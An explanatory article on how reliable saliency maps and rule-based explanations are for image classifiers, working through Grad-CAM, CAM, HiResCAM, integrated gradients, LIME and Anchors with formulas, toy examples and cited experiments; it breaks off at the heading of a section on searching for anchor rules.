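# Reliability of saliency maps and rule-based explanations for image classifiers

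## What a highlighted image region is supposed to tell you

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "dog", "ladybug" or "washbasin". The classifiers in common use are neural networks, which contain millions of numbers learned from example photographs, and nobody can tell from those numbers why a particular photograph was classified as "dog". Explanation methods try to explain predictions by marking part of the photograph. Some produce a saliency map, a heat map that scores each pixel or region by its importance to the prediction. Others produce a rule, roughly "as long as these patches are visible, the answer almost always stays 'dog'", and display the patches.

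Saliency maps and rule-based explanations are both local, meaning that each explains one prediction on one image, and both are made after training. Bau explains in *Salience Maps* (2024) that networks need this kind of explanation because their computations are long and hard to follow and because their inputs, single pixels, mean little on their own. Since the explanations are local, a highlight on one dog photograph is no evidence about the next one. The Alan Turing Institute lists this as a limitation of rule-based explanations, and it applies to saliency maps too.

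### From pixels to class scores

An image classifier takes in a colour photograph as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue, so an image of 32 by 32 pixels is 3,072 numbers. It outputs one number per class, called the class score or logit, and predicts the class with the highest score. A final step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Explanation methods often use the score instead of the probability, since the probability of "dog" can rise just because the score for "cat" has fallen.

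A convolutional network detects patterns by sliding filters over an image, as described in Stanford's CS231n course notes, *Convolutional Neural Networks (CNNs / ConvNets)*. A filter is a small block of learned weights, for example 5 by 5 pixels across three colour channels. At every position, the network multiplies the weights by the pixels underneath and adds up the products. The sum is large where the image resembles the filter's pattern. Together, the sums form a feature map, a grid showing where in the image that pattern appears. Filters in the first layer tend to respond to edges or blotches of colour. Later layers slide their filters over the previous layer's feature maps, and can respond to patterns as elaborate as a honeycomb or a wheel.

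A gradient measures how sensitive a score is to its inputs. If brightening one pixel by 0.01 while leaving the others unchanged raises the "dog" score by 0.05, the gradient at that pixel is 5. One backward pass through the network computes the gradient for every pixel and every cell of every feature map. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) warn in *CRAFT* that gradients can mislead about importance because they describe only tiny changes. A dog may be so unmistakable that slightly altering its fur hardly changes the score, although removing the dog would lower it sharply.

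A superpixel is a patch of neighbouring, similar pixels treated as one unit, such as an ear or a stretch of lawn. Superpixels make it practical to test how removing parts of an image affects the classifier's output, because there are a few dozen patches to work with instead of about fifty thousand pixels. A separate segmentation program draws their borders, which may not match anything the classifier responds to.

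### Four claims about a dog on grass

If a classifier labels a photograph of a dog on a lawn "dog" and an explanation method highlights the dog's head, the highlight could mean that the pixels there contributed to the score. It could mean that the head is sufficient, so the answer would still be "dog" if everything else were covered. It could also mean that the head is necessary, so the answer would change if only the head were covered. Or the viewer may take it to mean that the answer depends on the region where a person would look.

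Covering parts of the photograph can test whether a region is sufficient or necessary for the label "dog". Suppose the classifier still gives "dog" when it sees only the head, and also when it sees the body and tail with the head greyed out. The head is then sufficient but not necessary, and so is the rest of the dog. Suppose the lawn also raises the "dog" score, because many dogs in the training photographs stood on grass. If an empty lawn gives "golf ball" and the dog on a grey background still gives "dog", the lawn is neither sufficient nor necessary. The classifier used it anyway, though few people would point to it as evidence for a dog.

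The lawn can become necessary when the label is more specific. If the classifier predicts "malamute" but switches to "husky" when the grass is removed, the grass is necessary for the prediction, even though grass alone would never produce "malamute".

Researchers test such claims by covering parts of a picture. In 2014 work that Bau recounts, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus slid a small grey square across photographs and recorded how far the class score dropped at each position. The score for "Pomeranian" depended strongly on the dog's face. In many of their photographs, the score changed little when the square was almost anywhere else.

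Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, define these three terms exactly. A set of pixels is sufficient if the classifier still returns the original class when every other pixel is masked. It is necessary if masking only that set changes the class, and complete if it meets both conditions. Each definition also requires that no smaller part of the set would do.

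Their examples show that a "sufficient" region gives the same label when everything else is blank, but the confidence can be much lower, and restoring other parts of the same picture can change the label. ResNet50, a widely used convolutional network, classified one photograph as a washbasin with confidence 0.6. The sufficient set was a small scrap of the image that gave a confidence of only 0.04, though "washbasin" still came narrowly first among a thousand classes. The complete set reached 0.757, higher than the whole photograph, and masking it changed the answer to "toilet seat". In a ladybug photograph, restoring a few more pixels to a sufficient set (10 by the figure's caption, 20 by the text) changed the answer to "eft", a young newt.

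An image also has no single sufficient region. Exact search is computationally intractable, so *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) solves relaxed versions of the problem. Kelly and Chockler instead ranked the pixels by importance and added them in that order until the classifier predicted the original class again. The sufficient set averaged about 4% of the image with the ranking from their own tool, ReX, and about 14% with the ranking from LIME, which hides random sets of superpixels and fits a linear model to the classifier's responses. With rankings from the heat-map method Grad-CAM, it took about 2,600 pixels (near 5% of the image) on ResNet50 and about 30,500 (more than half) on Swin_t, a network of a different design.

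### Faithfulness and plausibility

Whether a person would look at a highlighted region is a fact about people, and one can check it without running the classifier. The usual terms for separating what people expect from what the model uses come from research on language models. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) sharply distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the prediction. For an image, a plausible explanation highlights what a person would expect, while a faithful one highlights what the model uses.

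A program that finds animal faces and colors them red would produce very plausible explanations for any dog classifier, even one that relies entirely on the grass in the background. A faithful map of that classifier would highlight the grass. This map would look wrong, but it would be more useful because it would show that the classifier ignores the dog.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should not be used to test faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's workings would not need the explanation. The same objection applies to comparing highlights with regions that people have marked by hand, which *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) describes as a common way to measure plausibility. They also do not count practical benefit as evidence of faithfulness. In their thought experiment, a system highlights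 random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users quickly learn to distrust the punctuation and make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) measured the two properties separately in *Grad-CAM*. To test faithfulness, they compared their heat maps with maps of how the score changed when they masked patches of the image. Over 2,510 images, the rank correlation was 0.254, where 1 means the same ordering of regions and 0 means no relation. Three earlier methods scored between 0.168 and 0.220. For a separate model that answers questions about images, they compared Grad-CAM with records of where people looked and found a correlation of 0.136. The masking comparison supports their claim that Grad-CAM was more faithful than the three earlier methods.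 It is much weaker support for calling Grad-CAM faithful outright, because the correlation is low and the masking maps are themselves only a proxy for what the network does.

Perfect faithfulness may be the wrong standard. Any explanation short enough to be useful leaves something out, so Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method to fail on some input. They prefer to rate faithfulness by degree for a particular model, task or kind of input. Nobody has settled how to measure those degrees. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because the available tests rest on different assumptions and their results vary across tasks and models.

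### Where, but not what

Even a perfectly faithful highlight does not show which property of the region affected the score. If the bright region covers a dog's flank, the outline of the back, the brown colour or the texture of the fur could be driving the score, and the heat map would look the same in each case. Similarly, *xAI-CV* (2025) notes that a saliency map of a bird does not distinguish a network that has learned "bird beak" from one that has learned "bright area". The reader supplies the interpretation, as *CE-FAM* (2025) also observes, and will usually choose the sensible one.

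In an example from Fel and colleagues, a ResNet50 classified a photograph of an astronaut on the moon as "shovel". An ordinary heat map highlighted regions of the picture but did not help explain the mistake. Their method, CRAFT, breaks the network's internal activity into recurring concepts, meaning visual properties a person can name, and shows where each occurs. It identified "dirt" and something like ski trousers, which people often wear when they shovel snow from a driveway. People name the concepts by looking at example image patches, so some guesswork remains, but the resulting explanation could be tested.

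A small experiment by Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, a set of lecture notes written largely by an AI model, shows that a heat map can locate the region a network relies on without revealing what matters there. The notes train a tiny network to tell cats from cars after adding a white square, 5 pixels wide, to the top-left corner of every car picture. The network learned to rely on the square, with 98% accuracy on test images that had it and 63% on images without it. On the marked images, Grad-CAM clearly succeeded in locating the square. Its brightest point fell inside the square every time, but never did for a network trained without the square. On the unmarked images, the brightest point still fell in that corner 92% of the time. Birchfield counts this as a success too, since the network does depend on the corner. But the corner of those images holds nothing unusual,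 and nobody studying the heat map alone would guess "white square". Finding out what matters in a region requires changing one property at a time, for instance by recolouring the fur while keeping its texture.

### Two families of method

Gradient-weighted heat maps are computed from the network's internals. The simplest kind colours each pixel by the size of its gradient and tends to be noisy. Grad-CAM adds up feature maps, weighting each by its average gradient for the chosen class. It needs only one forward pass and part of a backward pass, and it can give separate maps for "cat" and "dog" in a photograph that contains both. Its maps are coarse. For the older networks VGG and AlexNet, Selvaraju and colleagues used final feature maps of 14 by 14 cells, stretched to cover the whole image. Of the four claims, a Grad-CAM map comes closest to "the classifier used this region". Grad-CAM does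 not hide any part of the image, so it does not test whether the region is sufficient or necessary.

Rule-based methods that work on superpixels use only the classifier's inputs and outputs. The best known is Anchors (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018), which divides the image into superpixels, queries the classifier on many altered versions, and searches for a small set of superpixels whose presence almost always keeps the prediction the same. The paper calls its rules local, "sufficient" conditions, so they should be judged on whether they are sufficient. An anchor on a dog's head doesn't show whether the classifier would still predict "dog" if the head were hidden. How often the prediction stays the same also depends on which altered images the method tried.

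### What to settle before relying on a highlight

A heat map or a sufficient region is computed for one class, which may not be the one the viewer has in mind. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) presents a method that searches for the smallest set of pixels sufficient for a given class. On a photograph of an ice-cream sundae, the method found visibly different regions for two classes that the model recognised with similar confidence.

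Which of the four claims matters depends on the decision. Someone who wants to know whether a dog classifier that works on lawn photos will also work on beach photos needs to know whether the grass is necessary for the classification. Neither a rule under which the head is sufficient in one lawn photo nor a heat map that highlights the head answers that question.

A method that hides pixels has to replace them with something, such as grey, black, blur or part of another photograph, and the choice can change the result considerably. In a ten-image test in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, with only the selected pixels left intact, the average probability of the target class was 0.68 when the rest of the image was grey and 0.93 when it was blurred. Calling a region "enough" without specifying the fill is therefore incomplete.

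The size of the units and the number of images behind any general conclusion also matter. A 14-by-14 grid cannot separate a dog's collar from its throat, and a superpixel that covers parts of both the paw and the grass will credit both. Finally, it matters whether anyone has tested the highlight on the classifier itself, for instance by covering the region and reading the new score. If someone has only judged that the picture looks sensible, the highlight's faithfulness to the classifier is still unknown.

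## Making a Grad-CAM heat map

The steps below for making a Grad-CAM heat map follow Selvaraju and colleagues. The example network is VGG-16, an older design whose last convolutional layer produces 512 feature maps of 14 by 14 cells from a 224 by 224 pixel photograph.

### The steps

1. Choose a class, such as "dog", and a convolutional layer, usually the last one. Run the photograph through the network and keep that layer's feature maps A₁, A₂ and so on, together with the class score y.
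2. Run a backward pass from the score to the chosen layer. This gives a gradient for every cell of every feature map.
3. Average the gradients within each feature map. If a map has Z cells (196 here), the weight of feature map k is αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j).
4. Multiply each feature map by its weight, add the results cell by cell, and replace negative totals with zero: L(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i, j)).
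5. Enlarge the 14-by-14 grid to the size of the photograph by bilinear interpolation, which blends smoothly between neighbouring cells. Rescale the values to run from 0 to 1, colour them, and lay them over the photograph.

The averaging gives each feature map a single weight, so a map that responds to fur counts either in favour of "dog" everywhere in the photograph or against it everywhere.

Selvaraju and colleagues prefer the last convolutional layer because its feature maps respond to object parts and still record where those parts are. The fully connected layers that follow lose the positions because every output depends on every input. The researchers clip negative values in the heat map because negative cells probably belong to other objects in the picture. To test clipping, they compared a box drawn around the highlighted region with an annotator's box around the object. The error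 rate was 59.7% with clipping and 75.0% without it. Taking the absolute value of every gradient did slightly better, at 58.2%, although those maps looked a bit worse to them. The test supports clipping as a way to find objects, but it is not evidence that the maps are faithful to the classifier.

### What the map adds up to

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced the method that Grad-CAM generalises, class activation mapping or CAM. It works only on networks with a particular ending. After the last convolutional layer, such a network reduces each feature map to its average value, a step called global average pooling, and a single linear layer turns the averages into class scores. Let wₖ be the learned weight connecting feature map k to "dog", and let b be the bias, a constant that the network adds to the "dog" score for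 every picture. The score, as the University of Cambridge's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lecture gives it, is

y = Σₖ wₖ × (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ Aₖ(i, j) + b.

The CAM map applies the same weights to each cell separately:

M(i, j) = Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(i, j).

The order of the two sums in the score makes no difference, so one can add over feature maps first and over cells second. This gives

(1/Z) Σᵢⱼ M(i, j) = y − b.

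In other words, the unclipped map averages to the class score minus its bias. (Zhou and colleagues add up the cells where others average them, and set the bias to zero, so their map sums to the score.)

Grad-CAM produces the same picture on such a network. Raising any one cell by 1 raises its feature map's average by 1/Z and the score by wₖ/Z. Every gradient in that feature map is therefore wₖ/Z, and so is their average. The unclipped Grad-CAM map is M divided by Z, and its cells sum to y − b. The factor of Z disappears when the software rescales the map.

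A CAM map only shows how a score the network has already reported divides among the map's cells. Someone who sees a high "dog" score and then treats the bright highlight as further evidence of a dog has counted the same evidence twice. Suppose the four cells of a tiny map are 6, 2, −1 and 1, and the bias is 0.5. The cells average 2, so the score is 2.5. Clipping distorts this division slightly. With the −1 set to zero, the cells average 2.25, and adding the bias gives 2.75 instead of 2.5.

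This identity also provides a quick test of Grad-CAM software. On a network with this ending, the cells of the map for the feature maps that enter the pooling step should add up to y − b before clipping and rescaling. If they don't, the program is using another layer, a probability instead of the score, or a different formula.

CAM can't be used directly on networks with different final layers. To use it on VGG-16, one has to replace the fully connected layers with pooling and retrain the network, which raised the classification error from 30.4% to 33.4% in Selvaraju and colleagues' comparison. Grad-CAM needs no retraining and was about as good at drawing boxes around objects, with an error of 56.5% against 57.2% for CAM.

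### When averaging lights up the wrong cells

In the original VGG-16, the fully connected layers can give the same activity a large effect in one corner of a feature map and none in another. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) pointed out that averaging the gradients hides this difference. For example, suppose a network has one two-by-two feature map, and the class score is the sum of the map's top row.

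| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature map | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Gradient of the score | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean gradient | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Grad-CAM map | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| HiResCAM map | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The score is 4 and comes entirely from the top-left cell. The bottom-left cell has no effect on it, yet Grad-CAM makes the two cells equally bright. If the bottom-left value rises from 4 to 100, the score is still 4, but the Grad-CAM map has 2 at the top left and 50 at the bottom left. After rescaling, a viewer would notice only the irrelevant cell.

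HiResCAM, the alternative that Draelos and Carin propose, skips the averaging and multiplies each cell by its own gradient:

H(i, j) = Σₖ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j) × Aₖ(i, j).

If exactly one fully connected layer follows the last convolutional layer, the network computes the score by adding up these products and a bias. Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM then marks only locations that contributed to the score. The guarantee does not cover networks with several fully connected layers, such as VGG-16, or heat maps made from earlier convolutional layers.

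Their measurements are less informative than the proof. The measured distance between each method's maps and the locations the model used is 0 for HiResCAM in all 20 object classes and between 0.63 and 3.03 for Grad-CAM. But because of the proof, they used HiResCAM's own output as the locations the model used, so its distance had to be 0. They also had to modify a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121 to avoid global average pooling, since the two methods give identical maps on the standard versions.

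Crowd workers compared 250 pairs of maps without knowing which method had made which. For most classes, they more often judged Grad-CAM's highlight to be bigger, rounder and more focused on the named object than HiResCAM's. Grad-CAM's maps also overlapped the objects' true outlines slightly more, with 31.8% overlap against 29.1% on the modified ResNet. Averaging apparently made the maps more plausible but less faithful, which may partly explain why the problem went unreported for four years. In the chest CT scans that Draelos and Carin chose as illustrations, Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall for two lung abnormalities, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs.

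### A network that cannot see the bottom of the picture

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, studied networks in which part of the image cannot affect the score, so that any highlight there is certainly wrong. (A short version, *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls (Extended Abstract)*, followed at the IJCAI conference in 2025.)

One theorem concerns a small, untrained network with random weights, made up of one convolutional layer, a pooling step and one linear layer. Every linear weight attached to the lower half of the feature maps is set to zero, so that half cannot affect the score. If the network has more than 20 filters, the Grad-CAM value, averaged over random draws of the weights, is still positive at every cell whose patch of the image is not completely black. The guaranteed minimum for this average grows with the brightness of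 the patch and does not depend on which half the cell is in.

The theorem is weaker than it may sound. With random weights, a cell's value before clipping is as likely to be negative as positive, and clipping removes the negative values, so any cell with some activity has a positive average. The theorem does show that nothing in Grad-CAM's formula cancels out activity in a region that the score ignores. It does not cover trained networks, so the paper also includes an experiment.

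They trained a version of VGG-16 on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with the connections from the bottom 9 of the 14 rows of the final feature maps permanently set to zero. Cells in the upper rows still respond to pixels some way below them, so only the bottom 54 of the photograph's 224 pixel rows, or 24% of the image, have no influence on the output. The researchers call this area the dead zone. The masked network was still a realistic classifier. Its top five guesses included the right class for 87.0% of validation images, compared with 90.4% for the same network without the mask.

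Each test picture contained two animals of the same class, one of them in the dead zone. Each of the 100 pictures in the STACK-MIX set joined the top of one ImageNet photograph to the bottom strip of another. The 100 in the STACK-GEN set came from the image generator DALL·E 3, which was prompted to show one animal stacked on another, and were cropped to fit.

A map's score is the square root of the sum of its squared values inside the dead zone, divided by the same quantity for the whole map. The table gives this ratio times 100, averaged over the pictures. It is not the percentage of the highlight that falls in the dead zone. A uniform map would score about 49, which is 100 times the square root of 0.24, while a map that scores 22.7 has about 5% of its squared intensity in the dead zone.

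| Method | How it weights the feature maps | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | A separate gradient for each cell | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ScoreCAM | Score of the image when masked with that feature map | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| AblationCAM | Drop in score when that feature map is zeroed | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Grad-CAM | Average gradient | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| XGradCAM | Average gradient, rescaled by activity | 23.8 | 22.8 |
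| Grad-CAM++ | Weighted sum of positive gradients | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Opti-CAM | Weights that maximise the masked image's score | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| EigenCAM | Strongest shared pattern, whatever the class | 51.7 | 55.8 |

Grad-CAM scored less than half of what an even map would, so it favoured the relevant part of the picture. But the correct score was zero, and only HiResCAM achieved it. Grad-CAM's results also varied widely between pictures, with a standard deviation of 13.4 on STACK-MIX. Methods that use no gradients did about as badly as Grad-CAM, because they too give each feature map a single weight.

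The test was deliberately hard. A second animal of the right class guarantees strong activity in the dead zone, where an ordinary photograph might have only floor or grass, and few real networks have a whole band of weights set to exactly zero. The experiment shows that a reasonably accurate network can produce this error, but not how often the error misleads people in practice.

Although HiResCAM gets a perfect score, its maps are blank over the bottom 61% of the image because the gradients are zero in all nine masked rows. Only 24% of the image does not affect the network's output, so a blank area in a HiResCAM map does not prove that the network ignores the pixels there.

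The defect does not arise when all the cells of a feature map have the same gradient, because averaging equal numbers changes nothing. This is true at the last convolutional layer of networks that end in global average pooling and one linear layer, including standard ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets. The defect can arise in VGG-16, AlexNet and the earlier layers of a ResNet, because gradients there differ from cell to cell. Even in a ResNet map, each cell responds to a wide area of the photograph, so pixels that are not directly beneath a bright cell may also have mattered.

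### Other ways to use gradients

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) introduced the simplest alternative, which colours each pixel by the size of its gradient. The resulting maps show far finer detail than Grad-CAM's, but they are noisy.

Guided backpropagation, from *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), cleans up the noise by altering the backward pass. Many units in a network output zero when their input is negative. The review *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) explains that guided backpropagation passes a gradient back through such a unit only if the unit was active and the gradient is positive. The pictures are sharper, but they are no longer gradients of the score. In Selvaraju and colleagues' photograph of a cat and a dog, the guided maps for the two classes are nearly identical. Draelos and Carin cite work showing that the method partly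 reconstructs the input image, and that its maps stay convincing even after researchers randomise the network's weights, a test that Grad-CAM passes. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. The combined map shows crisp stripes and whiskers inside the Grad-CAM region, but this detail comes from guided backpropagation and has the same problems.

Integrated gradients, from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), compares the photograph x with a baseline image x′, often plain black. It adds up the gradients along a straight path from the baseline to the photograph, so it does not depend on tiny changes at a single point. If F is the network's output for the class, pixel value i receives

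(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt.

The contributions sum to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. As with the pooling identity, the map therefore divides up a known number. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists another common requirement, that an input with no effect on the output should receive zero. Integrated gradients meets this requirement, but Grad-CAM fails it in the two-by-two example. On the masked VGG-16, all three of these pixel-level methods would give the dead zone exactly zero because no gradient reaches it.

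Pixels that match the baseline receive no credit, even if the network relies on them. With a black baseline, for example, xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero for every black pixel, including those in a dog's black fur.

Integrated gradients also gives the same map for any two networks that compute the same function, a property that *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) calls implementation invariance. Grad-CAM may give different maps for two such networks, because its result depends on the feature maps inside each network.

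Grad-CAM++ keeps the feature maps but changes their weights. In *Grad-CAM++*, Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017) proposed this change because Grad-CAM tends to miss some objects when a picture contains several of the same class, and often highlights only part of an object. In their toy example, three feature maps respond to the object in 15, 4 and 2 of their 80 cells. Grad-CAM gives them weights of 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the smaller patches appear fainter. Grad-CAM++ drops negative gradients and multiplies each remaining one by its own coefficient, which is meant to even out the weights.

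In practice the coefficients have very little effect. Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, computed them for 10,000 images on VGG-16 and found that nearly all were close to 1/2, apart from a few extreme outliers caused by division by numbers near zero. With constant coefficients, the weights in the toy example would return to the ratio 15 to 4 to 2. Lerma and Lucas suggest that the better results reported for Grad-CAM++ come from dropping negative gradients. In networks that end in pooling, dropping them also removes the feature maps that count against the class, so the sum no longer equals the class score minus its bias.

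### Choices that change the picture

**Class.** Grad-CAM can make a map for any class, including one the network did not predict, which is often useful. For one photograph of a domed building, Zhou and colleagues' CAM maps marked the rounded top for "dome" and the flat lower part for "palace". But a clear highlight does not mean the network gave the class a high probability. Selvaraju and colleagues made tiny changes to a picture of a cat and a dog until VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and "boxer", the dog's breed, a probability of 1.1 × 10⁻²⁰. The Grad-CAM map for "boxer" still highlighted the dog. They count this as robustness, which is right for locating dogs, but anyone who saw only that map would assume the network had recognised a dog. A map should therefore always come with the name and probability of its class.

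**Score or probability.** The original method uses the class score, but Lerma and Lucas found programs that use the probability after the softmax. The two can give different maps. Writing p for probabilities, the gradient for class c is

∂p_c/∂A = p_c × (∂y_c/∂A − Σⱼ pⱼ ∂yⱼ/∂A),

where j runs over all the classes. The map then shows what favours "dog" over its rivals, which may be just what the user wants to know. When the probability is very close to 1, however, the expression in brackets is almost zero, and rescaling can turn numerical noise into a vivid heat map. Lerma and Lucas also found programs that use only positive gradients and still call the result Grad-CAM, so the name alone does not identify the calculation.

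Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM maps for "tiger cat" located the animal progressively less well when taken from earlier layers of VGG-16 and AlexNet. On a 200-layer ResNet, neighbouring layers mostly gave similar maps, but the maps differed more where the size of the feature maps changed. Keeping the best-looking map from several layers selects for plausibility, so it is better to choose the layer in advance. The last layer has the coarsest grid. Each cell of a 14-by-14 grid covers 16 by 16 pixels of a 224-by-224-pixel photograph, and in one of Selvaraju and colleagues' failures the maps missed the thin frames of bicycles. Enlarging the map hides this coarseness because the highlight's smooth outline comes from interpolation, not from the network.

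Grad-CAM clips negative values to zero, so a region that counts against the class looks the same as one that has no effect. If every cell is negative, the map is blank. A reply in the PyTorch forum thread *GradCam - Zero output* suggests mostly negative gradients as one possible cause and recommends inspecting the gradients and feature maps separately. Keeping the negative values and showing them in a second colour makes the two kinds of region distinguishable.

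**Normalisation.** Rescaling each map to run from 0 to 1 gives every map a bright spot, however weak the evidence, so a map that peaks at 0.003 can look identical to one that peaks at 30. The original values can be informative. In one test, Selvaraju and colleagues rejected a predicted class as absent from the picture when its map's maximum fell below a threshold. Grad-CAM was right 70.6% of the time, counting both correct rejections and correct locations, against 60.3% for a rival method. Comparisons across images should use a common scale, or at least report each map's maximum before rescaling.

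**Colours and thresholds.** Red usually marks the most important region, but one figure by Selvaraju and colleagues uses red for evidence for the class in the Grad-CAM panels and blue for it in the panels made by covering patches of the image. A rainbow scale can also make a gradual change in values look like a boundary. Turning the map into a box or outline requires a cut-off. Zhou and colleagues kept everything above 20% of the maximum, while Selvaraju and colleagues used 15%, which gives a larger region from the same map.

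### Vision transformers

Many newer classifiers are vision transformers, which lack the usual convolutional feature maps. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and represents each one as a list of numbers called a token. The tokens pass through a series of blocks, where a step called attention mixes information between them. Many designs add a class token, which doesn't correspond to any patch, and compute the class scores from that token alone.

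Grad-CAM requires turning the tokens back into a grid. In an example from the guide *XAI Recipes for the HuggingFace Image Classification Models*, the user drops the class token from a set of 145 and arranges the other 144 in 12 rows of 12. Each token is a list of numbers, and the numbers at the same position across the 144 lists form one feature map. A mistake in the rearrangement can scramble the heat map without causing an error message.

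The usual choice of layer also fails. The network uses only the class token after the last block, so the gradient at every patch token is zero and the map is blank. The user has to choose an earlier point where the patch tokens can still influence the class token, such as the input to the last block's attention step. Gradients there can differ between patches, so the pooling identity does not apply and averaging them can highlight the wrong patches, as it can in VGG-16.

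Cheng and colleagues (2025) show examples in which Grad-CAM fails to highlight the target object on a vision transformer. They are presenting a competing method, GradToken, so the examples may not be typical. In the same examples, displaying the attention values directly did not distinguish one target from another, and neither did combining them across layers. Mehri (2024), in *SkipPLUS*, cites further doubts about using the last layer's attention, since attention is only a small part of what each block computes. Bousselham (2025), in *LeGrad*, takes gradients with respect to the attention values instead of the tokens, which ties the map to a particular class.

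Some transformers, such as the Swin family, have no class token and instead average their final tokens, often a 7 by 7 grid. The pooling identity holds for these tokens, but Grad-CAM still ranked pixels poorly on Swin_t in Kelly and Chockler's test. This may be because each token contains information from other parts of the image by the last layer, so dividing the score correctly among the tokens may not divide it correctly among the image patches at the same positions.

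## Making a rule-based explanation with Anchors

Anchors uses only a classifier's inputs and outputs, so it works the same way on VGG-16, a vision transformer or a commercial service that returns only a label. It is much slower than Grad-CAM because it runs the classifier on hundreds or thousands of altered copies of the photograph.

### LIME, the forerunner

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, the method that Anchors builds on. LIME explains an image in four steps.

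1. A segmentation program divides the photograph into superpixels.
2. LIME makes altered copies. In each one it keeps a random selection of superpixels and greys out the rest, then records the probability f that the classifier gives to the chosen class.
3. Each copy gets a weight π = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls off.
4. LIME fits a linear model g = w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …, where zₖ is 1 if superpixel k is visible and 0 if it is hidden. The fit minimises the weighted squared error, Σ π (f − g)². To keep the explanation short, LIME first selects a fixed number of superpixels (ten in the paper's image example) and then computes their weights.

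The explanation highlights the superpixels with positive weights.

A linear model cannot show how superpixels interact. Suppose a dog's head is one superpixel and its body another. One classifier predicts "dog" only if both are visible, while a second predicts "dog" if either is visible. If LIME keeps each superpixel with probability 0.5 and counts every copy equally, it gives the head and the body a weight of 0.5 each for both classifiers. The two fits differ only in the constant w₀, which the heat map does not show.

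LIME's weights are meaningful only if the linear model roughly reproduces the classifier's outputs, which users can check. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) used 1,200 altered copies of each image, kept each superpixel with probability 0.7, and measured the fit before interpreting any map. The fit is often poor. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) found that on scanned documents the linear model accounted for an average of 22% to 57% of the variation, depending on how they divided the page.

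LIME is also slow, and its random sampling can change the explanation from run to run. Ribeiro and colleagues needed about 10 minutes to explain one prediction of Google's Inception network. In *Interpretable breast cancer classification using CNNs on mammographic images* (2024), LIME took 50.5 seconds per image, compared with 0.29 seconds for Grad-CAM, and repeated LIME runs on the same image produced substantially different explanations.

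### Precision and coverage

Ribeiro and colleagues designed Anchors to replace the linear model with a rule. A rule A is a set of superpixels, and an altered image meets it if all of them are intact. Let x be the original photograph, f(x) its label, and D the perturbation distribution, meaning the set of altered images with their probabilities. Precision is how often the label stays the same among altered images that meet the rule, and coverage is how often an altered image meets the rule at all:

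prec(A) = P(f(z) = f(x)), with z drawn from the images in D that meet A

cov(A) = P(z meets A), with z drawn from all of D.

A rule counts as an anchor if its precision reaches a threshold τ, which the paper sets to 0.95. If several rules qualify, Anchors selects the one with the largest coverage.

The classifier outputs "dog" only if both the head and the body are visible. We add a third superpixel, the grass, which does not affect its output. Each superpixel outside the rule stays in the picture with probability 0.5.

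| Rule | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0.25 | 1 |
| {grass} | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| {head} | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| {head, body} | 1 | 0.25 |
| {head, body, grass} | 1 | 0.125 |

With the empty rule, the head and body both remain in a quarter of the pictures. If the rule fixes the head, only the body varies at random. Fixing both makes "dog" certain, and adding the grass would only lower the coverage, so the anchor is {head, body}. For the classifier that accepts either part, {head} alone would have a precision of 1. The rules therefore distinguish the two classifiers, which LIME's weights could not do.

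A coverage of 0.25 means that about a quarter of the perturbed copies of this image keep every superpixel in the rule. It does not describe other dog photographs, because these superpixels exist only in this one. If each superpixel is kept with probability 0.5, a rule with n superpixels always has a coverage of 0.5ⁿ, so coverage depends only on the rule's length. Changing that probability can change both coverage and precision. If the software kept superpixels with probability 0.7, the coverage of {head, body} would rise to 0.49 and the precision of {head} to 0.7, with no change in the classifier.

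### Searching for the rule

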